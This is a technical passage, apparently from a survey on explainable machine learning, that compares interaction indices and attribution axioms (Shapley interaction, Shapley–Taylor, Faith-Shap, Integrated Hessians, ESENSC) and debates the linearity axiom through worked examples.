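Shapley's proof works because symmetry leaves only one unknown number in each unanimity game, and completeness determines it. If pairs also get scores, symmetry leaves two unknowns in u₁₂₃, a for each feature and b for each pair. Completeness gives only one equation, 3a + 3b = 1. The choices a = ⅓ with b = 0, a = 0 with b = ⅓, and a = 1 with b = −⅔ all satisfy it. The game u₁₂ is also undetermined, since 2a + b = 1 has many solutions. Linearity doesn't narrow the choice, because it extends any choice for the unanimity games to all other value functions. Infinitely many indices therefore satisfy all four axioms.

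At order two, the four axioms require each feature's own score plus half the score of every pair containing it to equal its Shapley value. In a unanimity game with t members, where each member scores a and each pair scores b, completeness requires t·a + b·t(t − 1)/2 = 1. Dividing by t gives a + b·(t − 1)/2 = 1/t, which is each member's Shapley value, and linearity extends the result to every model. Indices that satisfy the axioms therefore agree on each feature's overall share and differ only in how much of it they count as joint.

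### Recursion

The oldest of the three, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the Shapley value for single features and adds a recursive axiom, under which the score of a pair {i, j} equals i's score when j is always present minus i's score when j is always absent. The same rule builds scores for triples from those for pairs, and so on for larger sets. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proved in 1999 that only one index meets these conditions. Gevaert and Saeys explain that replacing single-feature completeness with 2-efficiency gives a Banzhaf interaction index instead.

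In u₁₂₃, each feature keeps its Shapley value of ⅓. To score x1 and x2 as a pair, first keep x2 present. That leaves an AND gate of x1 and x3, in which x1 gets ½. With x2 absent the output is always 0, so x1 gets 0. The pair's score is ½ − 0 = ½. The general formula is

I_S = Σ_{T⊆N∖S} [|T|!(n − |T| − |S|)!/(n − |S| + 1)!] · Δ_S v(T).

For the pair, the weights on the two discrete derivatives, 0 and 1, are both ½.

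These scores do not satisfy completeness over all groups. In the three-input AND gate, the single features already account for the whole output of 1, and the three pairs add another 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The excess grows with the number of features. In an AND gate with t inputs, each pair gets 1/(t − 1), so the pairs add t/2 to the total. With ten inputs, the scores for single features and pairs sum to 6, although the output never exceeds 1.

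Fumagalli and colleagues describe a correction called n-Shapley values that restores completeness. At order two, it keeps the pair scores and subtracts half of each pair's score from the score of each feature in the pair. In the example, each feature belongs to two pairs, so its score becomes ⅓ − ½·(½ + ½) = −⅙, and the feature and pair scores together sum to 1.

### Interaction distribution

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) keeps completeness and replaces recursion with an axiom called interaction distribution. In a unanimity game u_T, any proper subset of T with fewer than k members must get zero. The joint effect of a group with up to k members then stays with that group, and a larger group's effect goes only to its subsets of size k.

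The uniqueness proof starts with u_T. Dummy gives 0 to any group with a member outside T, and interaction distribution gives 0 to groups strictly inside T that are smaller than the maximum order. Symmetry and completeness then divide the value equally among the remaining groups. For u₁₂₃ at order two, single features get 0 and each pair gets ⅓. Linearity extends the result to all games, because every game is a weighted sum of the games u_T.

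Dhamdhere and colleagues show that such an index exists by adding the features in random order and scoring each pair by its discrete derivative at the set of features that arrived before both. In u₁₂₃, only the last pair to arrive scores 1, and each pair comes last in a third of the orders, so each pair's average score is 1/3. Single features get their addition scores, v({i}) − v(∅). The index is named for its resemblance to a Taylor series cut off at order k. The lower terms describe the function at the baseline, and the top terms include everything that the cutoff would otherwise leave out.

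### Best fit

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, consider both extra axioms less natural than Shapley's own. They start from the fact that the Shapley value is also the best additive approximation of the value function under a certain weighting. "Faithful" here has the approximation sense: for every subset S, the scores of the groups inside S should add up to roughly v(S). An index is faithful in this sense if it minimises

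Σ_S μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤k} E_T]²

for some positive weights μ, where E_T is the score of group T. An infinite weight means that the fit must be exact at that subset, and only the empty set and the full set may have one.

Each axiom then restricts the weights. Every index of this kind satisfies linearity. Symmetry holds exactly when the weights depend only on the size of S, and completeness holds exactly when the fit is exact at the empty and full sets. With dummy as well, Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index remains, with weights proportional to

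μ(S) ∝ (n − 1)/[C(n, |S|)·|S|·(n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. These are the weights that give the Shapley value at order one.

With three features, subsets of one and two features have equal weight. By symmetry, the approximation of u₁₂₃ predicts a when one feature is present and 2a + b when two are. Both true values are 0, and completeness requires b = ⅓ − a. We therefore minimise

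a² + (a + ⅓)²,

which gives a = −⅙ and b = ½. The table compares the three indices. The last three columns add up the scores of the groups present, which should ideally give 0, 0 and 1.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of scores | One present | Two present | All present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 5/2 | ⅓ | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
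| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 | −⅙ | ⅙ | 1 |

Faith-Shap's squared errors add up to ⅙, half the total for Shapley–Taylor. Its scores match the n-Shapley values in this example. The two methods differ for an AND gate with four inputs, where Faith-Shap gives −⅕ to each feature and 3/10 to each pair, while the n-Shapley values are −¼ and ⅓.

### What a negative score means

The score of −⅙ is a coefficient in an approximation, and reading it as the effect of a feature is misleading because no feature in u₁₂₃ ever lowers the output. The approximation uses only scores for single features and pairs to fit a function that is 0 until all three features are present and then 1. The pair scores must be large enough to bring the total to 1 when all three are present, and the negative single scores keep the predictions for smaller sets down.

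Changing the weights does not remove the problem. If subsets of one and two features have weights w₁ and w₂, the best fit is a = −w₂/[3(w₁ + w₂)], which is negative whenever both weights are positive. Every best fit that treats the three features alike and satisfies completeness therefore gives them negative scores. Shapley–Taylor's score of 0 would require w₂ = 0, which the definition excludes. Shapley–Taylor satisfies the same four axioms but is outside the class of methods that the Faith-Shap theorem covers.

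The scores also depend on the maximum group size, called the order. Under Faith-Shap, a feature in u₁₂₃ gets ⅓ at order one, −⅙ at order two and 0 at order three. Tsai and colleagues want an index to adapt in this way, but readers then need to know the order to interpret a feature's score.

The Faith-Shap paper gives an example that suits its method better. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of s ≥ 2 people produces s − p·s(s − 1)/2, where p is the chance that any two fail to cooperate. If p = 0.2, a group of five produces 3, but all eleven together produce nothing. Shapley–Taylor gives every person zero because nobody can produce anything alone. Since the full group also produces nothing, symmetry and completeness then force every pair's score to zero. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the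 formula. The coefficients of a quadratic fit describe this value function well because it is almost quadratic, but they do not describe u₁₂₃ well.

"Best fit" also depends heavily on how subsets are weighted. With eleven features, Faith-Shap gives a set of five features 1/126 of the weight it gives a single feature. Weighting all subsets equally produces a different index, Faith-Banzhaf. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only best-fit index that satisfies the axioms when 2-efficiency replaces completeness. Faith-Banzhaf is the better choice for predicting outputs on randomly chosen subsets.

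### The full decomposition

Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap disagree only because of the limit on group size. Without the limit, both return the Möbius coefficients, which in u₁₂₃ are 1 for the triple and 0 for every other group. The Shapley interaction index still gives 1 to the triple, ½ to each pair and ⅓ to each feature.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extend this decomposition to continuous inputs. Let x_T be the input with all features outside T at their baseline values. The synergy function of a group S is

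φ_S(f)(x) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} f(x_T).

A group's synergy is a function of the input x, and its value at a fixed input is a Möbius coefficient. For f = a + b·x1² + c·sin(x2) + d·x1·x2² with a baseline of zeros, each term is the synergy of one group: a for the empty set, b·x1² for x1, c·sin(x2) for x2, and d·x1·x2² for the pair. In general, a group's synergy is zero whenever any of its members is at the baseline.

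Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only way to score all groups that meets four conditions:

- *Completeness*: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Dummy*: a group that contains a dummy feature gets zero.
- *Linearity for zero scores*: adding a function in which a group scores zero does not change that group's score.
- *Baseline test*: if the output stays constant whenever all features outside a group are at the baseline, the group gets zero.

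The proof takes one synergy function at a time. Suppose a group S is scored on the synergy of a different group T. If S has a member outside T, its score is zero by the dummy axiom. If S is a smaller group inside T, T's synergy is zero whenever everything outside S is at the baseline, so S's score is zero by the baseline test. Only T itself can get a non-zero score from its synergy, and by completeness that score must be the synergy's full value. The third condition lets us combine the synergies without changing any score.

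The baseline test is the condition most open to dispute, because it treats a feature at its baseline value as absent. In the running example, with the baseline at (0, 0), x1 gets 2, x2 gets 0 and the pair gets 6. Moving the baseline to (½, ½) changes these values to 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5 for the same model and input. The interaction shrinks by three quarters, and x2 gains an effect of its own. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that these methods may then be unsuitable.

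### How attribution methods share out the terms

The full decomposition has up to 2ⁿ terms, too many to read, so attribution methods compress it into n scores. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) rewrite fourteen methods in terms of this decomposition. They expand the model as a Taylor series around the baseline and group the terms by the features that appear in them. The terms in each group add up to that group's Möbius coefficient. Each method gives each feature some fraction of each group's effect, and the methods differ in these fractions.

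Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room with the function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its own 3 plus a third of the joint effect of 2, which makes 3⅔. Occlusion, another name for removal scores, gives the book 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each.

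Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful allocation. A feature's independent effect must go entirely to that feature, a joint effect must go only to the features involved, and the shares of a joint effect must add up to the whole. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and a backpropagation method called DeepLIFT Rescale satisfy all three. The principles exclude some other methods, but they don't determine how to divide a joint effect among the features involved. For example, the Shapley value splits x1·x2² equally between the two features, while Integrated Gradients gives one third to x1 and two thirds to x2.

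As in Shapley's proof, linearity, dummy and completeness require a method to distribute all of each synergy within its own group. For methods that use only baseline and input values, symmetry makes the shares equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that methods that use gradients can reflect the shape of a synergy as well as its size.

The monomial theorem for Integrated Gradients is a special case of a result that also covers interaction indices. Under the same conditions, each rule for dividing monomials such as x1·x2² fits at most one method, so each rule has its own uniqueness theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the choice between rules depends on the goal of the explanation.

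### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients twice. The score that it gives feature i changes with the input, so it is a function like any other, and Integrated Gradients can explain that function too. The result, Γᵢⱼ, measures how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features,

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

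Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. By completeness, the sum of Γᵢⱼ over all j is feature i's Integrated Gradients score, and the sum over all i and j is f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as feature i's main effect, which is its score minus its interactions with other features.

ReLU networks pose a problem because they are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, which requires no retraining.

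A network that computes XOR illustrates how Integrated Hessians differs from Integrated Gradients. The network's output is high when exactly one of two features is on, so it is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions at these two points. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction at (1, 1) that cancels the positive effects of the separate features.

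However, Integrated Hessians can count part of an interaction as main effects. We can write XOR as x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, whose terms at (1, 1) are 1, 1 and −2, but Integrated Hessians gives ½ to each feature and −1 to the pair. For the product x1·x2, Integrated Gradients gives x1 the score ½·x1·x2. This score depends on both features, so applying Integrated Gradients again attributes half of it to x1 itself. The same happens with x2, so half of the interaction ends up as main effects. In the running example, Integrated Hessians gives x2 a main effect of 1.5, even though x2 has no effect when x1 is at its baseline.

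For a monomial with exponents mᵢ that add up to M, Integrated Hessians gives feature i a share of mᵢ²/M² and each pair a share of 2mᵢmⱼ/M². In x1·x2², the main effects therefore get 1/9 and 4/9, and the pair gets only 4/9. To keep a pair's synergy from going to main effects, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assign the synergy of each single feature or pair directly to that feature or pair, and use Integrated Hessians only to divide the terms that involve three or more features.

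Integrated Hessians is nevertheless practical for large inputs. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even an approximate Shapley interaction index, with 200 samples, would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. They also compared methods on a simulated task whose labels combined 20 pairwise interactions among ten features. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast its error rose. Integrated Hessians beat three other methods, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it also beat the approximate Shapley index. The text ranks Integrated Hessians higher, while a figure caption lists the Shapley index as an exception.

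### Two proposals from 2026

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) avoid the leak by holding one feature fixed. To break down feature i's score, they keep i present and treat the other features as players in a new game. The value of a set of players is the score that i gets when only those other features are present. The Shapley value of player j in this game is the meta-attribution from j to i. The score that i gets when all the other features are absent counts as its individual effect.

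In the running example, x1 has a Shapley value of 2 when x2 is absent and 5 when x2 is present. Its individual effect is therefore 2, and x2 contributes the other 3. The individual effect of x2 is 0, so x1 contributes all of x2's score of 3. The two contributions add up to the joint effect of 6. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, when the underlying scores are Shapley values, the two meta-attributions between a pair of features sum to the pair's Shapley–Taylor score at order two.

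The method works with any attribution method, including ones that use a language model's attention layers, and it can show that influence between two features is stronger in one direction. For x1 + x1·x2² at (1, 1), when the underlying method is Integrated Gradients, x2 contributes ⅓ to x1's score and x1 contributes ⅔ to x2's. With Shapley values, the two contributions are always equal. Because meta-attributions explain the underlying method's scores, they have the same faults. If that method multiplies each input by its gradient, the contributions are 1 and 2, and all the meta-attributions sum to 4, while the model's output is 2.

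*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) keeps the Möbius coefficients but changes how features share them. It explains the move from one input to another, such as from a refused loan application to a version that would succeed. The method divides each feature's move into m small steps, treats every step as a player and calculates each step's Shapley value. A feature's share is the sum of its steps' values.

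For x1·x2², if the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in m steps, x1's share is (2m + 1)/(6m). With one step the share is ½, the ordinary Shapley value. With two it is 5/12, and as m grows it approaches ⅓, the Integrated Gradients share.

Belahcen and Mussard call the ⅓–⅔ split the ground truth and the equal split biased, but their ground truth is the integral that their own method converges to, so the comparison cannot show which split is better. Their heart disease example has the same problem. Cholesterol's share of a joint effect changes from +0.0034 to −0.0044, and they call the positive sign an error without an independent measurement of the correct sign.

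Their other results suggest that the choice often matters little. The new method changed the ranking of features for 17 of 138 loan applicants (12.3%). In an image test, they changed the pixels of a handwritten 1 into those of a 7, starting with the pixels that each method scored highest. The network gave the 7 a probability of at least 50% after four changes with the new method and five with the equal split.

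### How many terms networks need

Sharing rules would matter less if a network's full decomposition had only a few large terms, because people could read those terms directly. A research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which calls the Möbius coefficients Harsanyi interactions, has gathered much of the evidence that only a few are large.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, call the decomposition faithful because it reproduces the network's output on all 2ⁿ versions of an input with some features masked. This holds for any function, since the coefficients are defined to make it true. It also explains why, on a network that detects commercials in TV news, the full decomposition had a mean squared error of practically zero over masked inputs, compared with 125.5 for the Shapley value, 182 for Shapley–Taylor at order two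 and 6,231 for the Shapley interaction index. The other methods used far fewer terms.

The claim that most terms are negligible, however, is an empirical finding about networks. Ren and colleagues examined language, image and tabular models and found that 10 to 100 terms were usually enough to approximate the output. They also tested the method on networks they had trained to compute known logical functions. The overlap between the largest terms and the true ones was 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index.

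Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tested three language models on 1,000 sentences. They chose ten words from each sentence as features, which allows 1,024 possible terms, and counted a term as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one. On average, about 29 terms were salient for OPT-1.3B, 51 for LLaMA-7B and 30 for Aquila-7B. The number varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B.

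They also prove an upper limit on the number of salient terms under three conditions:

1. Groups above a certain size have no joint effect.
2. On average, the output rises as more features become visible.
3. Masking features does not reduce the average output too sharply.

For the language models, the limit averaged between 184 and 293 terms, well above the actual counts. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The rest had a larger number of salient terms, between 43 and 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024.

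The limit is much weaker when positive and negative terms of the same size nearly cancel, and some functions have no sparse decomposition. Examples are parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones) and OR gates, such as a network that recognises sky if any one of several patches is blue. An OR of ten features is simple to state, but the decomposition can only express it through AND gates, so all 1,023 of its Möbius coefficients are either 1 or −1.

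The number of interaction terms depends on the extraction method as well as the network. Ren, Li and colleagues adjusted the baseline values within a narrow range to make the terms sparser. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) used a newer extraction method to obtain sparser terms than the original Harsanyi interactions. Even with 30 to 50 terms for a ten-word input, the full decomposition is several times longer than a list of attributions, so most readers will still want a rule for condensing it.

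## Linearity: whether explanations of summed models must add up

Most uniqueness proofs for the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients score simple pieces of a model and then add up the scores. Adding them up depends on linearity, so someone who doubts that axiom can accept every score for the pieces and still reject the scores for the whole model.

### The argument from ensembles

The usual case for linearity starts from ensembles, such as a random forest that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Suppose an ensemble averages two models, 4·x1 and 12·x1·x2. Its output is the running example, f = 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value gives the first model scores of 4 and 0 and the second 6 and 6. Their averages are 5 and 3, the same as the scores for f. The argument that a good method must behave in this way has three premises:

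1. The ensemble's output is the average of its members' outputs on every input.
2. An attribution divides a difference in output among the features, in the same units as the output.
3. The members affect the output in no other way, so with two members, half of what a feature contributes to each one reaches the ensemble.

It follows that a feature's score in the ensemble is the average of its scores in the members.

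The first premise is false for a forest that reports only the class with the most votes, because a majority vote is not an average. The second premise excludes scores expressed as percentages. In the example, x1 gets 100% of the first model's output and 50% of the second's, an average of 75%, but only 62.5% of f's output.

Even with all three premises, the argument covers only models built by averaging. The uniqueness proofs also apply linearity to a single network, which they split into AND gates that nobody built into it. Neyman's result shows that those gates can be built from the model's own value function, but the network still isn't an ensemble of them.

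Implementation invariance and dummy together extend linearity from ensembles to single networks. For any two models f and g, an ensemble that averages 2f and 2g computes f + g. By implementation invariance, a single network that computes f + g must get the same scores as the ensemble, which are the average of the scores for 2f and 2g. If g is zero everywhere, dummy gives it scores of zero, so the scores for f are half those for 2f. The same holds for any model, so the scores for f + g are the scores for f plus the scores for g. A critic who accepts linearity for ensembles but not for single networks must therefore reject implementation invariance or dummy.

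Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity on different grounds. They describe attribution as a "forced linearization", because a list of scores presents any model as a sum of separate effects. They argue that when the model is already a sum, the scores should preserve that structure. When they applied conditional Shapley values to the diabetes data, they found large violations of linearity, even for an ensemble of two trees of depth two. This is probably because each tree uses at most three of the ten features, and conditional scores change with the list of features.

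### The objection from game theory

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reports that game theorists have called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". It credits both phrases to *A Course in Game Theory*, a 1994 textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, but Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already used the second in *Games and Decisions* (1957) to compare additivity with Shapley's other two axioms. They argued that people may play a combined game differently from two separate ones, so its value need not be the sum of the two values.

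That reason does not apply to models. Two business partners may bargain differently when they negotiate two projects at once, but features do not bargain, and the output of f + g is always the output of f plus the output of g. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* raises a milder objection that still applies, calling additivity a desirable technical property whose normative appeal is arguably weaker than that of the other axioms.

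Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues have their own reason to doubt linearity. In their 2020 critique, they call the sum of two games "not especially meaningful". For models, however, the sum has a clear meaning. If v is the value function of f and w is the value function of g, then v + w is the value function of f + g, because averages add. This holds even for nonlinear models, provided the features and the baseline or data distribution stay the same. The remaining dispute is whether the explanation of f + g should depend only on the explanations of f and g.

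For additive models, the critics concede that it should. In a linear model with independent features, feature i gets its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). For 10·x1 + x2 at (1, 1), with averages of zero, the scores are 10 and 1. A rule that divides the total equally among non-dummies would give both features 5.5 and hide the difference between the coefficients. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* uses this rule to show that additivity seems necessary if scores are to mean anything for additive models. (Its printed formula divides by the number of dummies, where it needs the number of other features.)

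The critique's main example is a product of independent features that each average zero. If any feature is absent, the expected output is zero, so the Shapley value splits the output equally whatever the features' values are. With two features, x1 = 100 and x2 = 1, each gets 50, although raising x1 by one unit adds 1 to the output and raising x2 by one unit adds 100. The scores are as uninformative about which change would move the output most as equal division is for a linear model.

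This is a fair complaint about the Shapley value, but linearity does not cause the equal split. The value function is a single unanimity game multiplied by 100, so completeness and symmetry alone give each feature 50. Dividing the total equally among non-dummy features also gives each one 50, even though that rule violates linearity.

Linearity requires the product to be split the same way whether it stands alone or is one term in a larger model. A critic could accept an equal split of 6·x1·x2 on its own but still want x1 to get more of that term in the running example, where x1 also has a separate effect. But dropping linearity is not enough to allow this, because Young's theorem gives the Shapley value without assuming linearity.

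### Log-odds and probabilities

An ensemble's output may be an average on one scale but not on another. Many classifiers calculate log-odds z and convert them to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose two models give log-odds of 0 and 4, or probabilities of 0.5 and 0.982. The average of the log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881, but the average of the probabilities is 0.741. Linearity therefore connects the scores for the trees' probabilities to the scores for the forest's probability when a forest averages probabilities, and it connects the scores for log-odds when boosted trees add up log-odds.

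Linearity gives no way to convert one set of scores into the other. The table shows Shapley values for two classifiers at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Both classifiers have log-odds of 8 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

| Log-odds of the model | Log-odds scores | Probability scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5·x1 + 3·x2 | 5, 3 | 0.270, 0.229 |
| 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2 | 5, 3 | 0.440, 0.059 |

The log-odds scores are identical, but the probability scores are not, so no formula could calculate the second pair from the first.

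With two features and a single baseline, switching from log-odds to probability cannot reverse the ranking, because the difference between the two Shapley values is v(x1) − v(x2) and higher log-odds always mean a higher probability. A third feature makes a reversal possible. If the log-odds are x2 + 3·x3 + 3·x1·x3 and every feature is 1, the log-odds scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 1.5, 1 and 4.5, while the probability scores are 0.013, 0.121 and 0.365. x1 drops from second place to last because it has an effect only when x3 is present, and x3 alone already raises the probability to 0.95.

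Averaging over a distribution of baselines adds further disagreements. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studies logit and probit models with two independent, normally distributed features. Both models convert a linear score to a probability, logit with the logistic curve and probit with the cumulative normal curve. The paper compares three outputs of the same model: the linear score, the probability and the final yes-or-no decision.

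Their formulas can be applied to a probit model with an intercept of 1, coefficients of 1, and features that average 0 with standard deviations of 2 and 1. For an applicant whose features are both exactly average, the scores are:

| Output explained | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.135 | 0.048 |
| Decision to accept | 0.239 | 0.089 |

A feature at its average value gets a score of zero on the linear scale but a positive score on the probability scale, because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. Low values of the feature reduce the probability by more than high values increase it, so variation in the feature lowers the expected probability. Fixing the feature at its average removes that variation and raises the expected probability.

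Kumar and Chandran also find cases in which a feature's sign, or which feature matters most, changes with the output being explained. For the yes-or-no decision, two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cut-off can get very different Shapley values. They conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. The Shapley value is still unique and linear for each output, so the choice of output has to depend on what it is used for. They note that a bank might use the probability to estimate its default rate and the decision to handle an individual application.

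### Keeping linearity and dropping the rest

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) keeps linearity as a reasonable requirement for any attribution method, without further argument, but drops the completeness and dummy axioms as too restrictive. If a model depends on only one feature, those two axioms together assign that feature the whole difference in output, and linearity extends this to every sum of one-feature functions.

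For other smooth models, they split the model into a linear approximation at a chosen point and a remainder. All methods that satisfy the three axioms agree on the linear part. They also prove that if the model is nearly linear, the scores for the remainder are small under any method whose scores change little when the model's outputs change little.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the axioms are restrictive. In the running example, the linear approximation at (0, 0) is 2·x1, which gives scores of 2 and 0. The Shapley value adds 3 to each feature's score from the remainder, more than the linear part contributes in total. The axioms leave the most room for disagreement in models with strong interactions, which are the models people most need help understanding.

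Their alternative starts from models so simple that the right explanation should be obvious. For two features between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Take an indicator function, which is 1 inside a rectangle a < x1 ≤ b, c < x2 ≤ d and 0 elsewhere. Give x1 a score of d − c if it lies between a and b, and zero otherwise. Give x2 a score of b − a if it lies between c and d, and zero otherwise.
2. Approximate the model by dividing the unit square into small rectangles and treating the output as constant on each. The approximation is then a weighted sum of indicator functions.
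3. Use linearity to add up the scores for these functions with the same weights.
4. Make the rectangles smaller and take the limit.

The lengths in the first step reflect how strict each condition is. If the rectangle covers 90% of the range of x2 but only 10% of the range of x1, most values of x2 satisfy the condition on x2, so the condition on x1 does more to explain why a point lies inside. For such a point, x1 scores 0.9 and x2 scores 0.1.

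In the limit, the scores become

A₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy and A₂ = ∫₀¹ f(x, x2) dx.

Each feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other feature varies evenly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this partial dependence.

For the running example at (1, 1), the scores are 5 and 4, which sum to 9 instead of 8. They satisfy linearity, since they are the sum of the scores for 2·x1, (2, 1), and for 6·x1·x2, (3, 3). But x2 gets a score of 1 for 2·x1, which does not depend on x2. Subtracting the model's average output from each score corrects this, and the running example's scores become 2.5 and 1.5 after subtracting its average of 2.5. Each new score is the average change in output when that feature alone is set to 1 in a baseline drawn uniformly from the square. The new scores satisfy dummy but not completeness, since they sum to 4 and the difference to explain is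 5.5. Because the method is not complete, an impossibility theorem about methods that are both complete and linear does not apply to it.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau combine linearity with a continuity condition, which requires that if a sequence of models converges uniformly to f, their scores converge to the scores for f. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, each score is then a weighted total of the model's outputs at different points. The weights can be negative and can depend on the feature and the input, but not on the model. For example, the Shapley value of x1 at (1, 1) puts a weight of ½ on each of f(1, 0) and f(1, 1), and −½ on each of f(0, 0) and f(0, 1).

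The theorem places no further restriction on the weights. They come from the scores chosen for the indicator functions, and different choices reproduce several existing methods. Someone who rejects the scores for the indicator functions therefore has no reason to accept the final scores.

The continuity condition is also stronger than it looks, because it excludes Integrated Gradients. The function sin(n(x1 − x2))/n approaches zero everywhere as n grows, but its slopes in x1 and x2 stay at 1 and −1 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated Gradients therefore gives the two features scores of 1 and −1 for every n.

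### Giving up linearity to save computation

ESENSC, the rule that Hiraki and colleagues designed to avoid the cost of exact Shapley values, goes the other way. None of its five axioms is linearity. In symbols, with N as the full set of features, the average of a feature's addition and removal scores is

bᵢ = ½[v({i}) − v(∅)] + ½[v(N) − v(N∖{i})].

A feature is active if at least one of the two differences is not zero. The remainder is

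R = v(N) − v(∅) − Σᵢ bᵢ.

If k features are active, each active feature gets bᵢ + R/k and each inactive feature gets zero. The calculation uses v for the empty set, the full set, each single feature and each set missing exactly one feature. For 20 features that is 42 values, compared with 1,048,576 for an exact Shapley value.

The model x1·x2·x3 + x4, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros, shows that the rule violates linearity.

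| Model explained by ESENSC | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2·x3 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two rows above | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |
| x1·x2·x3 + x4 as one model | ⅜ | ⅜ | ⅜ | ⅞ |

The averages bᵢ and the remainder R add up across models, but the number of active features does not. The product alone has a remainder of −½, which three features share equally. Adding x4 to the model makes it a fourth active feature, so it receives a quarter of the remainder even though it contributes nothing to it.

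Dividing the remainder among all features would restore linearity, but it would give x4 an attribution of −⅛ in the model x1·x2·x3, which does not use x4. By Shapley's theorem, only the Shapley value satisfies all four of the theorem's axioms. With four or more features, the Shapley value depends on more than 2n + 2 subsets, so any rule limited to 2n + 2 subsets must violate at least one axiom, and ESENSC violates linearity.

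Hiraki and colleagues keep part of linearity through a restricted version of a condition called differential marginality. The full condition, which follows from symmetry and additivity together, says that if the difference between what features i and j add to each subset is the same in two models, the difference between their scores must also be the same. Together with completeness and dummy, it uniquely determines the Shapley value. Hiraki and colleagues require it only when both features are active in both models and the two models have the same set of active features.

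Their uniqueness proof shows how the weaker condition still does its work:

1. The axioms other than the limit on subsets already make all 2n + 2 of the subsets above relevant. With four or more features, the limit then excludes every other subset.
2. If R is zero, some model with only pairwise interactions has the same values on those subsets. The axiom that splits pairwise interactions equally gives its features the scores bᵢ.
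3. If R is not zero, subtract it from v for the full set and for every set that lacks one feature. This leaves each bᵢ unchanged and makes the new remainder zero. Restricted differential marginality keeps the gaps between active features' scores the same, so each active score differs from bᵢ by the same amount, and completeness sets that amount at R/k.

ESENSC saves computation by ignoring some subsets, but it can miss features that matter only in those subsets. In the model x4 + x1·x2·(1 − x3), turning on x3 cancels the joint effect of x1 and x2. With all four features on, the Shapley values are ⅙, ⅙, −⅓ and 1, while ESENSC gives 0, 0, −¼ and 1¼. ESENSC treats x1 and x2 as irrelevant because neither has any effect alone or when all the other features are present. It also gives x4 a value of 1¼, although x4 adds exactly 1 to every subset.

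Sometimes the rule cannot produce an explanation. If an alarm goes off when at least two of four sensors are on, no sensor triggers it alone, and turning off any one sensor when all four are on does not stop the alarm. No feature is active, but the explanation must still account for the difference of 1 between the outputs with all sensors on and all sensors off. Hiraki and colleagues exclude such models from their theorem and prove that, with four or more features, no rule could satisfy all five axioms if these models were included.

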